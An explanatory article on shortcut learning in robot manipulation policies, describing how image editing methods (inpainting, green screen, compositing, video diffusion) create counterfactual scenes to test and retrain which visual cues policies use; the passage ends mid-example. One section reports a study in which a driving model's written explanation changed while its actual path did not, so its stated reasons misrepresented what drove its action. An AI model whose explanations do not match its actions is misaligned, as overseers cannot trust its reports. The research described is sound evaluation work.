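# Generative scene editing to test and correct which visual cues robot policies rely on

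## What does it mean for a robot policy to rely on the wrong visual cue?

Many robots now learn to handle objects from recorded demonstrations. A person steers the arm through a task while cameras record the scene, and a neural network learns to produce the person's movements from the images. The trained network is called a policy. It maps camera images, the robot's own state and often a written or spoken instruction to robot actions. A policy can succeed often and still base its actions on something irrelevant to the task, such as the tabletop, an object not used in the task or the camera angle. Generative scene editing is a way to find these dependences and remove them through training. It changes one part of a recorded camera image, using an image generator or a green screen, and leaves the rest unchanged.

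*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) describes two cases of this problem. In one, Xing and colleagues tested three generalist policies, which are built to perform many different tasks. All three had been trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a pool of separately collected datasets with more than a million recorded episodes. The tests took place in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates scenes from two of those datasets, Bridge and RT-1. When told to put the spoon on the towel, a task that occurs in the Bridge data, all three policies consistently went to pick up a coke can, a task that occurs only in the RT-1 data.

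The other case involved a real arm, and it is easier to analyze because Xing and colleagues built the training data themselves. They started with π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a policy that outputs robot actions and is built on a pretrained vision-language model. They trained it further on two sets of 20 demonstrations. In one set, the instruction was to place a tissue bag on a plate, and every image came from the left camera. In the other, the instruction named a snack bag, and every image came from the right camera. Both bags were on the table throughout. When the researchers asked for one bag but used the camera that had been paired with the other, the policy fetched the bag associated with the camera instead of the one they had asked for.

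Human raters scored this behaviour from a video of every trial. A trial got 1 if the robot clearly carried out the other task, 0.5 if it hesitated or reached somewhere between the two objects, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded. In a real-robot experiment of this design, π0 averaged 0.6, with a success rate of 0.2. These figures are rough because each condition had only ten trials, and the 0.6 score shows that the camera angle did not determine the robot's behaviour in every trial. Still, 40 demonstrations were enough for the camera angle to override a plain instruction in a model with extensive pretraining.

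This result can occur even when nobody skews the data on purpose. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave VLAs new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. π0.5, a successor to π0, completed the instructed task in 13.2% of trials and instead completed the task it had been trained on in that scene in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%.

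### Learning from demonstrations

Learning of this kind is called imitation learning, and its simplest form is behavioural cloning. The training data are pairs of an observation oᵢ and the action aᵢ that the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise the average of ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ), where ℓ measures the gap between the predicted and the recorded action. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) point out in *GABRIL* that nothing in this procedure forces the policy to use the cues the demonstrator acted on. The image contains the spoon, the towel, the edge of the table and perhaps a window. The policy can lower its error by using any of these that correlates with the action in the data.

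When deployed, the policy runs in a closed loop. It outputs an action or a short run of actions, the robot moves, the cameras deliver new images, and the cycle repeats. In a closed-loop test, then, the policy's actions determine what it sees next. Comparing a policy's predictions with a stored demonstration is a different test and takes much less work, because the stored images stay the same whatever the policy predicts.

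Most of the relevant set-ups have a fixed camera that views the table from outside, and many add a wrist camera mounted near the gripper. Fang and colleagues used both with their real arm. The fixed camera's background stays the same throughout a demonstration, so a policy can easily use it to tell one set of demonstrations from another. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so its background shifts constantly, and the target may fill the frame just before the grasp. When a set-up has both cameras, any change to the apparent scene has to be made consistently in both views.

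### What counts as a shortcut

Xing and colleagues divide the factors that produce an observation x into two groups. Task-relevant factors u, such as the instruction and the target's position, determine the correct action y. Task-irrelevant factors v, such as the background and the camera viewpoint, have no effect on it, so p(y | x) = p(y | u). A policy has learned a shortcut when its output also depends on v, so that π(y | x) ≠ π(y | u). Changing v while holding u fixed then changes what the policy does.

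A policy can learn a shortcut when u and v are not independent in the training data, that is, when p(u, v) ≠ p(u)p(v). In the two-bag experiment, the policy could infer from the camera which bag to fetch. In a pool of datasets like OXE, the dependence arises because each laboratory records its own tasks in its own room. Xing and colleagues give an information-theoretic argument that it grows stronger as the datasets become narrower and overlap less. It is less clear why a network would then rely on the image rather than the instruction. Xing and colleagues suggest that images in OXE differ more between datasets than instructions do, and that networks fit large, simple differences first. Fang and colleagues point out that people demonstrate few tasks in any one scene, and that a VLA typically receives far fewer text tokens (a few dozen) than image tokens (hundreds or thousands).

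The definition covers what the policy does, not how it computes its actions. This matters for camera viewpoint because a policy must account for the camera's angle to convert a position in the image into a position on the table, and doing so is not a shortcut. A policy has used the viewpoint correctly if it makes the same movement from either camera when the bag, its location and the instruction are the same.

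Cue reliance is the degree to which a policy's actions depend on a given feature of the image, whether or not they should. A policy that has to fetch a spoon, for example, should rely heavily on the spoon. A shortcut is a narrower kind of reliance, on a feature that predicts the action in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A policy can also fail in a changed scene without having learned a shortcut. A new tablecloth can cause a failure simply because the image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, even if the policy never used the old tablecloth to choose its actions. A robot that confidently fetches the wrong bag gives much better evidence of a learned link than one that gropes and misses, so it was sensible to score the shortcut separately from success.

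A policy that ignores v is not necessarily good either. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a policy robust if its output distribution stays the same when someone changes the irrelevant factors and holds the relevant ones fixed. They note that a policy that always outputs zero meets this definition perfectly.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes much the same problem under the name causal confusion. In its example, a car learns to drive from camera images. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and a policy that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause. A second policy, with the dashboard masked out, drives better despite having less information. In the notation above, the brake light belongs to v.

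The two ideas differ mainly in where the misleading link comes from. De Haan and colleagues focused mostly on traces of past actions. The driver brakes, the light appears in the next image, and the driver is usually still braking. With the spoon and the two bags, the link comes from how people assembled the datasets, and it would exist even if each demonstration were a single frame. Later work uses the older term more loosely. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a robot arm that depends on the colour of the background or on unimportant objects near the target, which is a shortcut in the sense defined here.

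### Why a good test score does not rule out a shortcut

Researchers usually test a learned system on new examples of the same kind as its training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy problem to show why this cannot expose a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location. A rule based on shape or on the number of white pixels would have scored just as well on the original test, since the moons were also smaller.

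The two bags have the same structure. Below are two rules that a policy might have learned, and the bag that each would fetch.

| Camera | Instruction | Pairing in training data? | Rule "obey the instruction" | Rule "go by the camera" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Tissue bag | Yes | Tissue bag | Tissue bag |
| Right | Snack bag | Yes | Snack bag | Snack bag |
| Left | Snack bag | No | Snack bag | Tissue bag |
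| Right | Tissue bag | No | Tissue bag | Snack bag |

Both rules would score perfectly on a test that keeps the training pairings, however many trials it ran. More generally, if v determines the relevant part of u in the data, then that part equals h(v) for some function h, and a policy that computes h(v) will match the demonstrations as closely as one that uses u.

A standard score on the LIBERO benchmark doesn't show how well a policy can do from the picture alone. With the instruction present, Fang and colleagues measured average success rates of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, 96.9% for π0.5 and 94.2% for π0. When they deleted the instruction and reran the same tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials and π0.5 in 51.7%, while π0 dropped to 18.5%. Policies that had scored within three points of each other were now up to about 50 points apart. LIBERO-Goal was the exception among the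 groups of tasks. Its scene stays fixed and only the instruction specifies the task, and none of the three policies succeeded in much more than 10% of trials without it.

These were closed-loop tests, so letting the policy act does not by itself solve the problem. It does help with the brake light, because once the policy drives, its own actions replace the expert's and the old correlation breaks down. De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from Wang and colleagues in which a policy with access to the car's past path predicted held-out demonstrations better than a policy without it, but covered little more than half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely. By contrast, a tabletop or camera angle stays the same whatever the arm does, so the link between scene and task lasts the whole trial.

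To break the link between u and v, a tester has to change v and leave u alone. The correct action then stays the same, so any systematic change in the policy's output must be due to v. In causal inference, this is called an intervention. The tester sets a variable to a chosen value, whereas ordinary testing only observes the values that happen to occur together. De Haan and colleagues describe the matching experiment for the human driver, in which switching the dashboard light on or off by hand does not change the driver's braking.

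### Changing the world and changing the picture

There are three ways to make such a change. The most direct is to alter the physical scene, for example by laying a cloth on the table, removing a bystander object, or moving the camera. Shadows and reflections then change automatically, the new arrangement is consistent across all camera views, and the robot can act in it. But a person has to set up the scene and reset it after each trial, and the objects never return to exactly the same places.

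In a simulator, the experimenter changes the stored state of the scene, and the program computes new images and physics from it. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a cube and pass it from one hand to the other with six other cubes lying about. When they removed the six cubes, performance fell sharply. The policy may have used the cubes as landmarks, or it may only have done worse because the view was unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues obtained a more informative result when they removed the object of the trained task and kept their new instructions. Average success across three VLAs rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, whereas unfamiliarity would have lowered it. This kind of control requires a scene that exists in simulation.

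The remaining option is to change only the image. A counterfactual edit is a copy of a recorded image in which one chosen factor is changed and the rest is meant to stay the same. The table, the robot's recorded joint positions and the demonstrator's recorded action are untouched. Xing and colleagues made such edits by cutting an object out of recorded frames, filling the hole with generated background (inpainting) and pasting in a different object. They also used an image generator to turn left-camera images into approximations of the right camera's view.

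Editing a recorded image changes the policy's input but not the physical scene. A box painted into the arm's path cannot stop the arm, and the next frame still shows the result of the demonstrator's movement, whatever the policy would have done. An edited recording can therefore show that a policy's predicted action changes, but not whether the robot would then have failed at the task.

Counterfactual edits can be used to test a policy or to train it. To test it, one runs the policy on the original image and on the edited copy, then compares the actions. Xing and colleagues showed that policies trained on huge mixed datasets take shortcuts, but they acknowledge that they did not show which features those policies use, and they name counterfactual evaluation as one way to find out. In the spoon example, one could replace the tabletop, then the can, then the lighting, and see which change stops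 the arm from going to the can. For training, one pairs the edited image with the action from the original recording and adds the pair to the data. Now v varies while the correct action stays the same, which weakens the correlation that made the shortcut work. Both uses depend on the edit changing v and nothing else that matters to the action.

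## How is a recorded robot scene edited?

An editing method has to determine which pixels may change and where the new ones come from. Methods are easiest to compare by following a single frame through each. *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) edits a demonstration of the instruction "place coke can into top drawer". A frame from partway through shows an open drawer, the counter around it and a robot arm holding the can.

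An edit must leave the pixels in the protected region unchanged. This region includes the arm and the can but not the countertop. The drawer is a borderline case because the policy has to find it, but its contents could vary. Each edited frame keeps its recorded action, so an edit that shifted the can or the drawer would pair the image with a movement that no longer fits it.

### Filling a masked region

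ROSIE, a method from Yu and colleagues, works by inpainting. It begins with OWL-ViT, a detector that takes a few words and returns boxes around matching objects. An added component traces the object inside each box to produce a mask, a grid the size of the image that marks which pixels to replace. For the example frame, the program makes separate masks for the open drawer, the arm and the can, then subtracts the arm and can from the drawer, leaving only the visible inside of the drawer. To put a distractor on a table, the program detects the table and everything on it, then picks a patch that overlaps none of the objects.

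A person or a language model then writes a text prompt for the new content. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-3 the original task and the intended new one, and it proposed a description of the new object and the words the detector should search for. In the example, the added text describes a coke can in the opened drawer.

Imagen Editor, a diffusion model, then fills the mask by starting from random noise and removing it in steps to produce an image. The model also takes the surrounding image and the prompt as input, so the can it generates should match the lighting and angle of the drawer. The program repeats this for every frame of the demonstration.

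An edited demonstration has new images but keeps the original actions. If the edit changes the task, the instruction changes too. Yu and colleagues masked the object in the gripper, turned it from a green chip bag into a cloth, and changed the instruction from "pick green rice chip bag" to "pick blue microfiber cloth". They also replaced the tabletop in front of the robot with a marble sink. The generator edits each frame separately, so an added object may look different from one frame to the next.

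In *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery*, Pakdamansavoji, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues (2025) edit only distractors. Suppose a frying pan and an orange sit on the counter beside the drawer. One model, Florence-2, detects and names the objects, and another, SAM-2, traces their outlines. The program identifies the target from the instruction and excludes it from editing. It also excludes any object whose bounding box exceeds 40% of the image's height or width, because editing very large objects tends to produce major artefacts. It then performs one of three operations on a copy of the image.

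Removal deletes a random selection of the distractors. The program merges their masks and dilates the result, expanding it outwards by a set amount to smooth the edges and cover the shadows. It then passes the image to LaMa, an inpainting model that extends the surrounding texture into the hole. The pan's outline does not include its shadow, so without dilation the shadow would stay on the counter, and LaMa might also spread the dark pixels at the edge into the hole. A policy that had used the pan as a landmark could then use the shadow instead. Too much dilation can extend the mask into a neighbouring object, possibly the target.

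Restyling changes an object's surface but keeps its shape and pose. The program takes a texture from a public collection of photographed patterns, lays it over the object's mask, and adjusts brightness, hue and saturation. A wooden block might get zebra stripes, for example. This is the most contained of the three operations because the object still occupies the same pixels.

Replacement swaps one object at a time. The program expands the object's mask and uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to fill it with an object named in a prompt. The prompt can specify the same kind of object with a different appearance, or another household item of similar size proposed by a small language model. In one example, a grey dish cloth replaces a graphite pan. The size should be similar so that the robot's recorded path remains plausible, since a tall vase in the pan's place might block the arm. Pakdamansavoji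 and colleagues call this requirement action-label consistency, meaning that the recorded action should still be appropriate for the edited image.

Inpainting can slightly alter pixels outside the mask, because many models compress the whole image into a numerical code and then decode it. Copying the original pixels back into those areas afterwards solves this.

### Editing the whole image by instruction

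Other methods use no mask. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) give the generator Imagen 3 an image and a written instruction, and it returns a complete new image. For the drawer frame, the instruction might be to add a person near the counter or to turn the lighting blue.

Editing the whole image allows a wider range of changes than cutting out and filling one region. Blue light falls on everything in view, including the arm and the can. Majumdar and colleagues also edited images to imitate a change in table height, which moves every object relative to the overhead camera. When an object is added, the generator can adapt the rest of the picture, for example by drawing a shadow beneath it.

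The drawback is that only the wording of the instruction protects the arm and the can from being changed. When Majumdar and colleagues wanted to add a black trash can beside a pink mat, five of the prompt's six sentences restricted what else could change. One begins "Preserve all details of the objects on the mat, their poses". The generator can fail to follow such instructions. Yu and colleagues show an example in which InstructPix2Pix, an earlier editor of this kind, altered the whole scene when they wanted to add one thing, and they report that it often made images unusable for training.

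One safeguard is to check the results. Majumdar and colleagues generated four versions of each edit and had a vision-language model compare them with the original. The model chose the best version or rejected all four, and they discarded the image if it rejected them all. *Worlds in One Demo* (2026) adds a repair step to a similar procedure. The editor receives an image with bright green patches over the areas to remove and an instruction to fill them, erase the robot and leave all other pixels unchanged. A separate reviewer model looks for unintended changes. If it finds any, the system writes a corrected prompt based on the reason for the failure. Such checks should catch a missing object, but a reviewer model could easily overlook a can that has moved by a few pixels, which can be enough to affect a grasp.

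Instruction-based image editors learn what to preserve from examples. According to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a common way to build training pairs for background changes is to segment the foreground, invert the mask to cover the background, and inpaint that area. The finished editor can run without a mask, even though masks were used to make its training data.

When several cameras recorded a scene, Majumdar and colleagues edited each view separately with the same prompt, so an added object may differ in shape or position between views.

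### Recording in front of a green screen

Segmentation is easier if someone prepares the scene before recording. *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation* (Teoh, Patidar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called GreenAug. The team either moves the task objects into a permanent green-screen area or, if an object is fixed, such as an oven, brings the screen to it. To film the coke can this way, one would cover the wall and countertop in green and leave the arm, can and drawer visible.

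Chroma keying then separates the foreground from the green by colour. Teoh and colleagues used a simple algorithm by Cannon with three settings, which are the key colour and two tolerances, α and β. Let d be the difference between a pixel's colour and the key colour, leaving brightness aside. The mask value M is then

- 0 if d is below α, so the pixel counts as screen
- (d − α) / (β − α) if d lies between α and β
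- 1 if d is above β, so the pixel counts as foreground

Teoh and colleagues set the tolerances α and β to 30 and 35 for a drawer-opening task, and to 15 and 25 for stacking cups. In the drawer task, a pixel with d = 32 would get M = (32 − 30) / (35 − 30) = 0.4. Intermediate values like this suit the edges of objects, where one pixel covers part of the can and part of the cloth.

GreenAug has three variants. GreenAug-Rand fills the green-screen area with a random texture from a fixed set of several thousand. GreenAug-Gen uses Stable Diffusion to fill it from a prompt such as "photorealistic kitchen". GreenAug-Mask trains a second network to find the foreground without a green screen, using frames with random textures in the screen area as inputs and the masks from chroma keying as targets. It then uses the network's masks to black out the background. The first two variants change only the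 training images, but GreenAug-Mask must also process every camera image while the robot is running, so a mistake by the network damages the image the policy receives.

Chroma keying can replace an object as well as a background. Teoh and colleagues keyed on a cup's particular shade of green and had the generator draw other graspable objects in its place. In a visual check with several green objects in view, they could change one without changing the others.

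The main restriction is that a green screen has to be there during the recording, so it cannot help with existing datasets such as OXE. A wrist camera may also turn past the edge of the cloth, and whatever it captures there stays in the image.

### Generating a background and pasting the robot onto it

Another method is to generate an entirely new background and paste the original robot and objects on top. Combining two images according to a mask is called compositing. *RoboAug* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with ordinary recordings.

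Editing a recorded scene first requires a mask of everything that determines the action, including the arm, the objects it handles, the containers it puts them in and any obstacles that matter to the task. A person draws and labels boxes around these items in one frame per task. In the first frame of every other demonstration, a detector proposes boxes, and the vision model DINOv2 converts the contents of each box into a list of numbers. The program gives each proposed box the label of the hand-drawn box with the most similar numbers. SAM-2 then outlines the item in each box and tracks it through the rest of the demonstration.

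Stable Diffusion generates the new background from a text description. The descriptions draw on 500 templates for tabletop materials, of which 58% are wood, 35% stone and the rest composites. The generator never receives the recorded image, so it has no opportunity to redraw the arm. The two pictures meet only in the compositing equation:

I_aug = M · I + (1 − M) · I_bg

I is the recorded image, I_bg is the generated background, and I_aug is the result. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask M is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to replace, the reverse of an inpainting mask.

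Suppose the can is red, with colour values (200, 30, 30), the recorded countertop is white, at (240, 240, 235), and the generated background is brown wood, at (150, 110, 70). A pixel on the can has M = 1, so

1 · (200, 30, 30) + 0 · (150, 110, 70) = (200, 30, 30)

The can keeps its exact colour. A pixel on the countertop has M = 0, so

0 · (240, 240, 235) + 1 · (150, 110, 70) = (150, 110, 70)

The white counter becomes wood. The equation also works with the fractional values from chroma keying. With M = 0.4, a pixel on the edge of the can becomes (170, 78, 54), a blend of red and brown.

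The edit protects the right pixels only if the mask is accurate. If segmentation misses the can, its pixels get M = 0 and are replaced with wood, while the recorded action still closes the gripper at that spot. Wang, Wu and colleagues warn that a policy trained on such images can learn to grasp empty space. If the mask instead includes a strip of countertop around the can, that strip stays white in every copy, and the policy can keep using it as a cue. Even with a perfect mask, the can keeps the highlights and reflections of the original room because its pixel colours don't change.

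RoboAug generates the background without information about where the can is or the angle from which the camera sees the counter. As a result, the wood may slope the wrong way, and the drawer may seem to float. *RoboEngine* (Yuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the generator the foreground mask and a description of a scene. The generator then produces a room that fits the robot and objects, ideally with a surface where one is needed. The program combines this background with the original robot and objects.

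Yuan and colleagues also annotated 3,800 images from more than 35 robot datasets, down to the robots' cables, and retrained a general segmentation model on them to produce better robot masks. On 97 test images, retraining raised the overlap between the model's robot masks and the annotations from 0.63 to 0.86 (1 is a perfect match). Neither RoboAug nor RoboEngine requires camera calibration, which measures where each camera is and how it projects the scene.

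### Editing whole videos and several cameras

The frame with the coke can is one of hundreds, and a second camera on the robot's wrist may have recorded the same moment from close up. Editing each image separately can produce a different countertop at each step and in each view. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating the new surroundings once and computing how they would look from each camera.

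The program finds the robot without a segmentation model. It uses the arm's recorded joint positions to pose a 3D model of the robot, then projects this model into each calibrated camera's view. The resulting silhouette is the mask. For the task objects, a language model turns the task description into search terms for the segmentation model SAM 3. The program dilates these object masks by six pixels. This enlarges the protected region so that the edit does not alter the edge of the can, whereas dilation in NICE enlarges the area to be replaced.

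Next, the program reconstructs the scene without the robot. For each fixed camera, it takes up to 96 frames spread over the demonstration, ignores the protected pixels, and computes the median of the remaining values at each position. If the arm covers one spot on the counter in 40 of 96 frames, the median of the other 56 values gives the colour of the bare counter. Something that passes through briefly has little effect on the median. If the arm or an object covers a spot in every frame, the image generator has to fill it in.

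The generator, FLUX, uses this picture and a prompt to produce an edited image of the static scene. It also produces a cubemap, six images that form the walls, floor and ceiling of a room around the robot. For a fixed camera, the program can use one background image throughout. For a wrist camera, it calculates the camera's position at each step from the recorded robot state and renders the room from there. To edit the work surface, the program fixes a new texture to the plane of the table and projects it into each view. Finally, it pastes the original robot and objects on top.

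All cameras therefore show the same new surroundings, and adding frames takes little extra generation. However, the method needs the calibration, which many existing recordings may lack. The work surface is also a flat plane in this model, so the method suits new textures better than new objects that should stand up from the table.

Video diffusion models take another route to consistency by generating a run of frames together, so an added object should keep its appearance over time. *RoboVIP* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for masked inpainting. The can may be outside the wrist camera's view at the start, which makes it hard to segment. The program therefore looks up when the gripper closed and gives that part of the wrist video to a model that names the object. It then searches for the named object in the other views. The diffusion model receives the masked views stacked in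 one tall image and fills them in together. It also takes a text prompt and pictures of objects to include, which come from a pool of about a million that the researchers cut out of robot datasets. The recorded actions stay unchanged.

*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) edits recorded scenes without masks. A vision-language model describes the scene and then changes one attribute in the description, such as the colour of an object or the material of a surface. The program reduces every recorded frame to its edges, and a video model redraws the demonstration from those edges and the new description. It generates the two camera views separately, using the same description and random starting point for both. Another model then sharpens the video. The robot's instruction also changes to match the new scene, so a request for a black bowl might become one for a red metal bowl. Finally,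 the program pads and trims the video so that every new frame lines up with its recorded action.

The edges hold outlines roughly in place. Kim and colleagues found a correlation between the edges before and after editing of 0.80 for the outside camera and 0.70 for the wrist camera, against 0.96 for neighbouring frames of a recording. But the edges contain no colours, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the appearance changes beyond the attribute they edited. A redrawn video with a red can may also have a different counter and arm. If a policy then acted differently, one could not tell whether the can's colour was responsible.

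*CRAFT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the recorded scene in a simulator, varies the demonstration there and keeps the simulated runs that succeed. A video model then turns the edges of the simulated video into realistic footage, guided by an instruction and, for most kinds of change, a real reference image. CRAFT can change the lighting, background, object colour, object position, camera viewpoint and even the robot, and can produce wrist and outside views together. The actions come from the simulator, so they can change along with the scene. A video with an object in a new place is useful training data, but it is not a counterfactual edit in the sense used here, because the correct action has changed too.

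The requirements and guarantees of these methods compare as follows.

| Family | What it can change | What it keeps unchanged | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked inpainting | Chosen objects and surfaces | Pixels outside the mask, exactly if the program copies them back | Detection, segmentation and inpainting models |
| Whole-image editing by instruction | Almost anything visible, including lighting | No guarantee | An image editor and a way to check its output |
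| Green screen | Whatever the screen covers | Pixels keyed fully as foreground | A screen during recording, with colour settings for each task |
| Separate background and compositing | Everything outside the protected region | Protected pixels, if the mask is right | Accurate masks, but no camera calibration |
| Rendering a generated scene | Surroundings and work surface, in all views | Protected pixels, if the mask is right | Calibrated cameras, a 3D robot model and recorded joint positions |
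| Video diffusion with masks | Background and tabletop objects | Protected regions guide the generator, but an exact copy requires pasting them back | Masks for every view and a large video model |
| Video diffusion from recorded edges | Colours, materials and background | Outlines, approximately | A large video model, but no masks or calibration |
| Video diffusion from simulation | All of these, plus object positions, viewpoint and robot | Agreement between video and simulated action, approximately | A simulator and 3D models of the objects |

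## How does an edit show what a policy relies on?

If a policy has learned to go by the tabletop, it should predict a different action when the tabletop in its input changes. The basic test is therefore to run the policy on the original frame and on the edited copy and measure how far apart the two outputs are. Let o be the original image, õ the edited one, π the policy and d a measure of distance. Over T frames, the average difference is

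D = (1/T) Σₜ d(π(oₜ), π(õₜ))

D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, call a version of this quantity action drift. An action usually mixes units, such as metres of movement, radians of rotation and a number for the gripper, so without rescaling, the component with the largest numbers would dominate. D'urso and colleagues rescale each component using statistics from the training demonstrations, then take the length of the difference.

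D compares the policy's outputs on the two images and does not use the demonstrator's action, so a policy can score well and still be wrong on both images. For example, the policy that always outputs zero, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues used to show the limits of robustness, would get D = 0 for every edit.

### Action, internal representation or task success

The predicted action is the easiest output to compare because it requires only stored images. D'urso and colleagues computed drift for tens of thousands of simulated samples in about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

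A second option is to compare the policy's internal representations, the lists of numbers that an inner layer of the network computes from each image. Majumdar and colleagues measure the distance between such representations. This distance can register a change that has little effect on the current action, but later layers may discard that change, so a shift in the representation does not prove that the feature affects behaviour. An obvious change in the image also does not always leave a clear trace inside the policy. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) plotted images with fog, blur, altered lighting and other corruptions, first by features of the input and then by the internal features of OpenVLA, a widely used VLA. The types of corruption formed more distinct groups in the input features.

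The third option is whether the robot completes the task. Sobolewski and colleagues define the benefit of removing corruption k as

Δₖ = r(c; s) − r(c without k; s)

Here r is the probability of failure, c is the set of corruptions present, and s is the scene and instruction. People usually want to know how much removing a corruption would reduce r, but measuring this takes repeated runs from the same starting state, with and without the corruption. If a robot failed in 70 of 100 runs with fog and 40 of 100 without, the estimated benefit of removing the fog would be 0.30, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.13 either way. Testing this one corruption would take 200 runs.

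Some policies also generate text explaining their actions, and an edit can change the text without changing the action. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed from the camera images an object that the policy's text had given as a reason for its manoeuvre. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the object. In one scene, the text changed from describing a nudge right around a stopped truck to describing a nudge left because of another vehicle, but the predicted path stayed roughly the same. Someone who read only the text would have concluded that the truck determined the manoeuvre.

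### How BYOVLA scores a region

An early method built on the action difference is BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA"), which Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) describe in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*. In one experiment, a real arm had to put a carrot on a yellow plate in a toy kitchen, with an orange, a blue towel, a knife, a green cup and a donut nearby as distractors.

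To choose which regions to test, the procedure first uses GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to list the objects and background areas that are irrelevant to the task. GPT-4o receives the first camera image, the instruction and five worked examples. A segmentation model then outlines each listed object or area.

Next, the program alters one region at a time. It blurs objects and adds random noise to backgrounds, because Hancock and colleagues found that blurring a background barely changed the predicted movement. The policy predicts a short run of actions for the original image and another for the altered one. The score for region r is

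Δ(o, r) = (1/KT) Σₖ Σₜ ‖aₖₜ − ãₖₜ‖

where a and ã are the actions for the original and altered images, T is the length of the run, and K is the number of times the program samples the policy. For Octo, which samples its actions at random, K was 5. OpenVLA always gives the same action for the same input, so one sample was enough.

The full formula weights each action component. Hancock and colleagues counted only the three translation components, so the score is a distance in metres. They reasoned that rotation and gripper commands mattered little because the arm started directly above the target. But one of the most common failures in their trials was closing the gripper too early, and the score does not measure changes in the gripper command.

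To set the threshold, the BYOVLA team blurred irrelevant objects in the first image from 60 environments in BridgeData V2, a collection of robot demonstrations. A quarter of the scores were above about 5 mm. After a few trials in their kitchen, they lowered the threshold to 2 mm for objects and settled on 1 mm for backgrounds. In one trial, the method flagged the towel, the orange and the donut, but not the knife or the cup. During operation, BYOVLA inpaints the flagged objects and recolours the flagged backgrounds before the policy sees the image.

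The threshold was practical for deciding which objects to remove, but it is weaker evidence of what the policy relies on. The arm's predicted movement might shift by 2 mm just because a blurred donut is unfamiliar to the policy. The scores for objects and backgrounds also come from different alterations, so comparing them does not reveal whether the towel matters more than the wall.

### What to compare the score with

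A raw score of a few millimetres means little without something to compare it with, and a sound test needs at least three comparisons.

Some of the difference between a policy's predictions before and after an edit can come from random sampling. If a policy samples its actions at random, two predictions for the same image will differ, and averaging the distances between predictions doesn't cancel this out because distances cannot be negative. Suppose the predictions scatter along one axis in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mm. Two samples from the same image will then be 1.13 mm apart on average, which is more than BYOVLA's threshold for backgrounds. Averaging more distances by raising K makes the estimate steadier but doesn't lower it. The tester can measure this baseline by comparing two batches from the original image, or reduce it by using the same random numbers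 for both images. A large difference may also be harmless. D'urso and colleagues point out that a policy may have more than one valid way to do a task, and it may have switched to another.

Researchers can also compare an edit with a control edit, in which they ask the editor to redraw a region with the same content. For example, they can mask a white countertop and ask for the same white countertop. Any change in the robot's action then comes from the editing process. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes such a control for models that answer questions about images. An editor removed one object from each image, and in the control the same editor was instructed to preserve the content. Removing an object shifted the models' answer probabilities more than the control did, which is evidence that the models were responding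 to the missing object and not just to the editing.

Editing leaves traces, including some outside the mask, that a person may not see. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports a study in which 153 participants judged whether images were real or edited. Restoring the original pixels outside the mask changed their judgements by 15.5 percentage points for faces but by only 0.6 points, which was not significant, for indoor scenes without faces. Automatic detectors, however, rely on these image-wide traces, and a robot policy might respond to them too, even if an edited kitchen looks unaltered to the person who checks it. If the tester restores the pixels outside the mask after the real edit, the control edit needs the same treatment.

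The third comparison is a positive control, an edit that should change the action, such as removing or moving the target object. If the predicted movement barely changes even then, the tester can't conclude from a small background score that the policy ignores the background. The policy may be relying mainly on the arm's joint positions at that moment, or the chosen frames may come from a part of the task where every plausible action is the same.

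Manalu and colleagues used a cruder reference: they blanked the camera input and expressed other effects as a share of the resulting change in the car's path. Rewriting the driving decision in the text generated by one model, Alpamayo-1.5, changed the path about 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Using blank cameras as the reference makes policies easier to compare, but a blank image is far outside the training data. Changing the target object is a better reference for measuring the effect of a tabletop or a distractor.

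This example uses invented numbers to show how the comparisons work together. A policy has to pick up a can from a white counter. The tester runs it on 200 recorded frames and measures the average change in the predicted hand position.

| Comparison (invented data) | Average change |
|---|---|
| Same original image, sampled twice | 1.5 mm |
| Control edit: white counter replaced with a regenerated white counter | 4.1 mm |
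| Background swap: white counter replaced with wood | 4.6 mm |
| Positive control: can moved 10 cm to the left | 31 mm |

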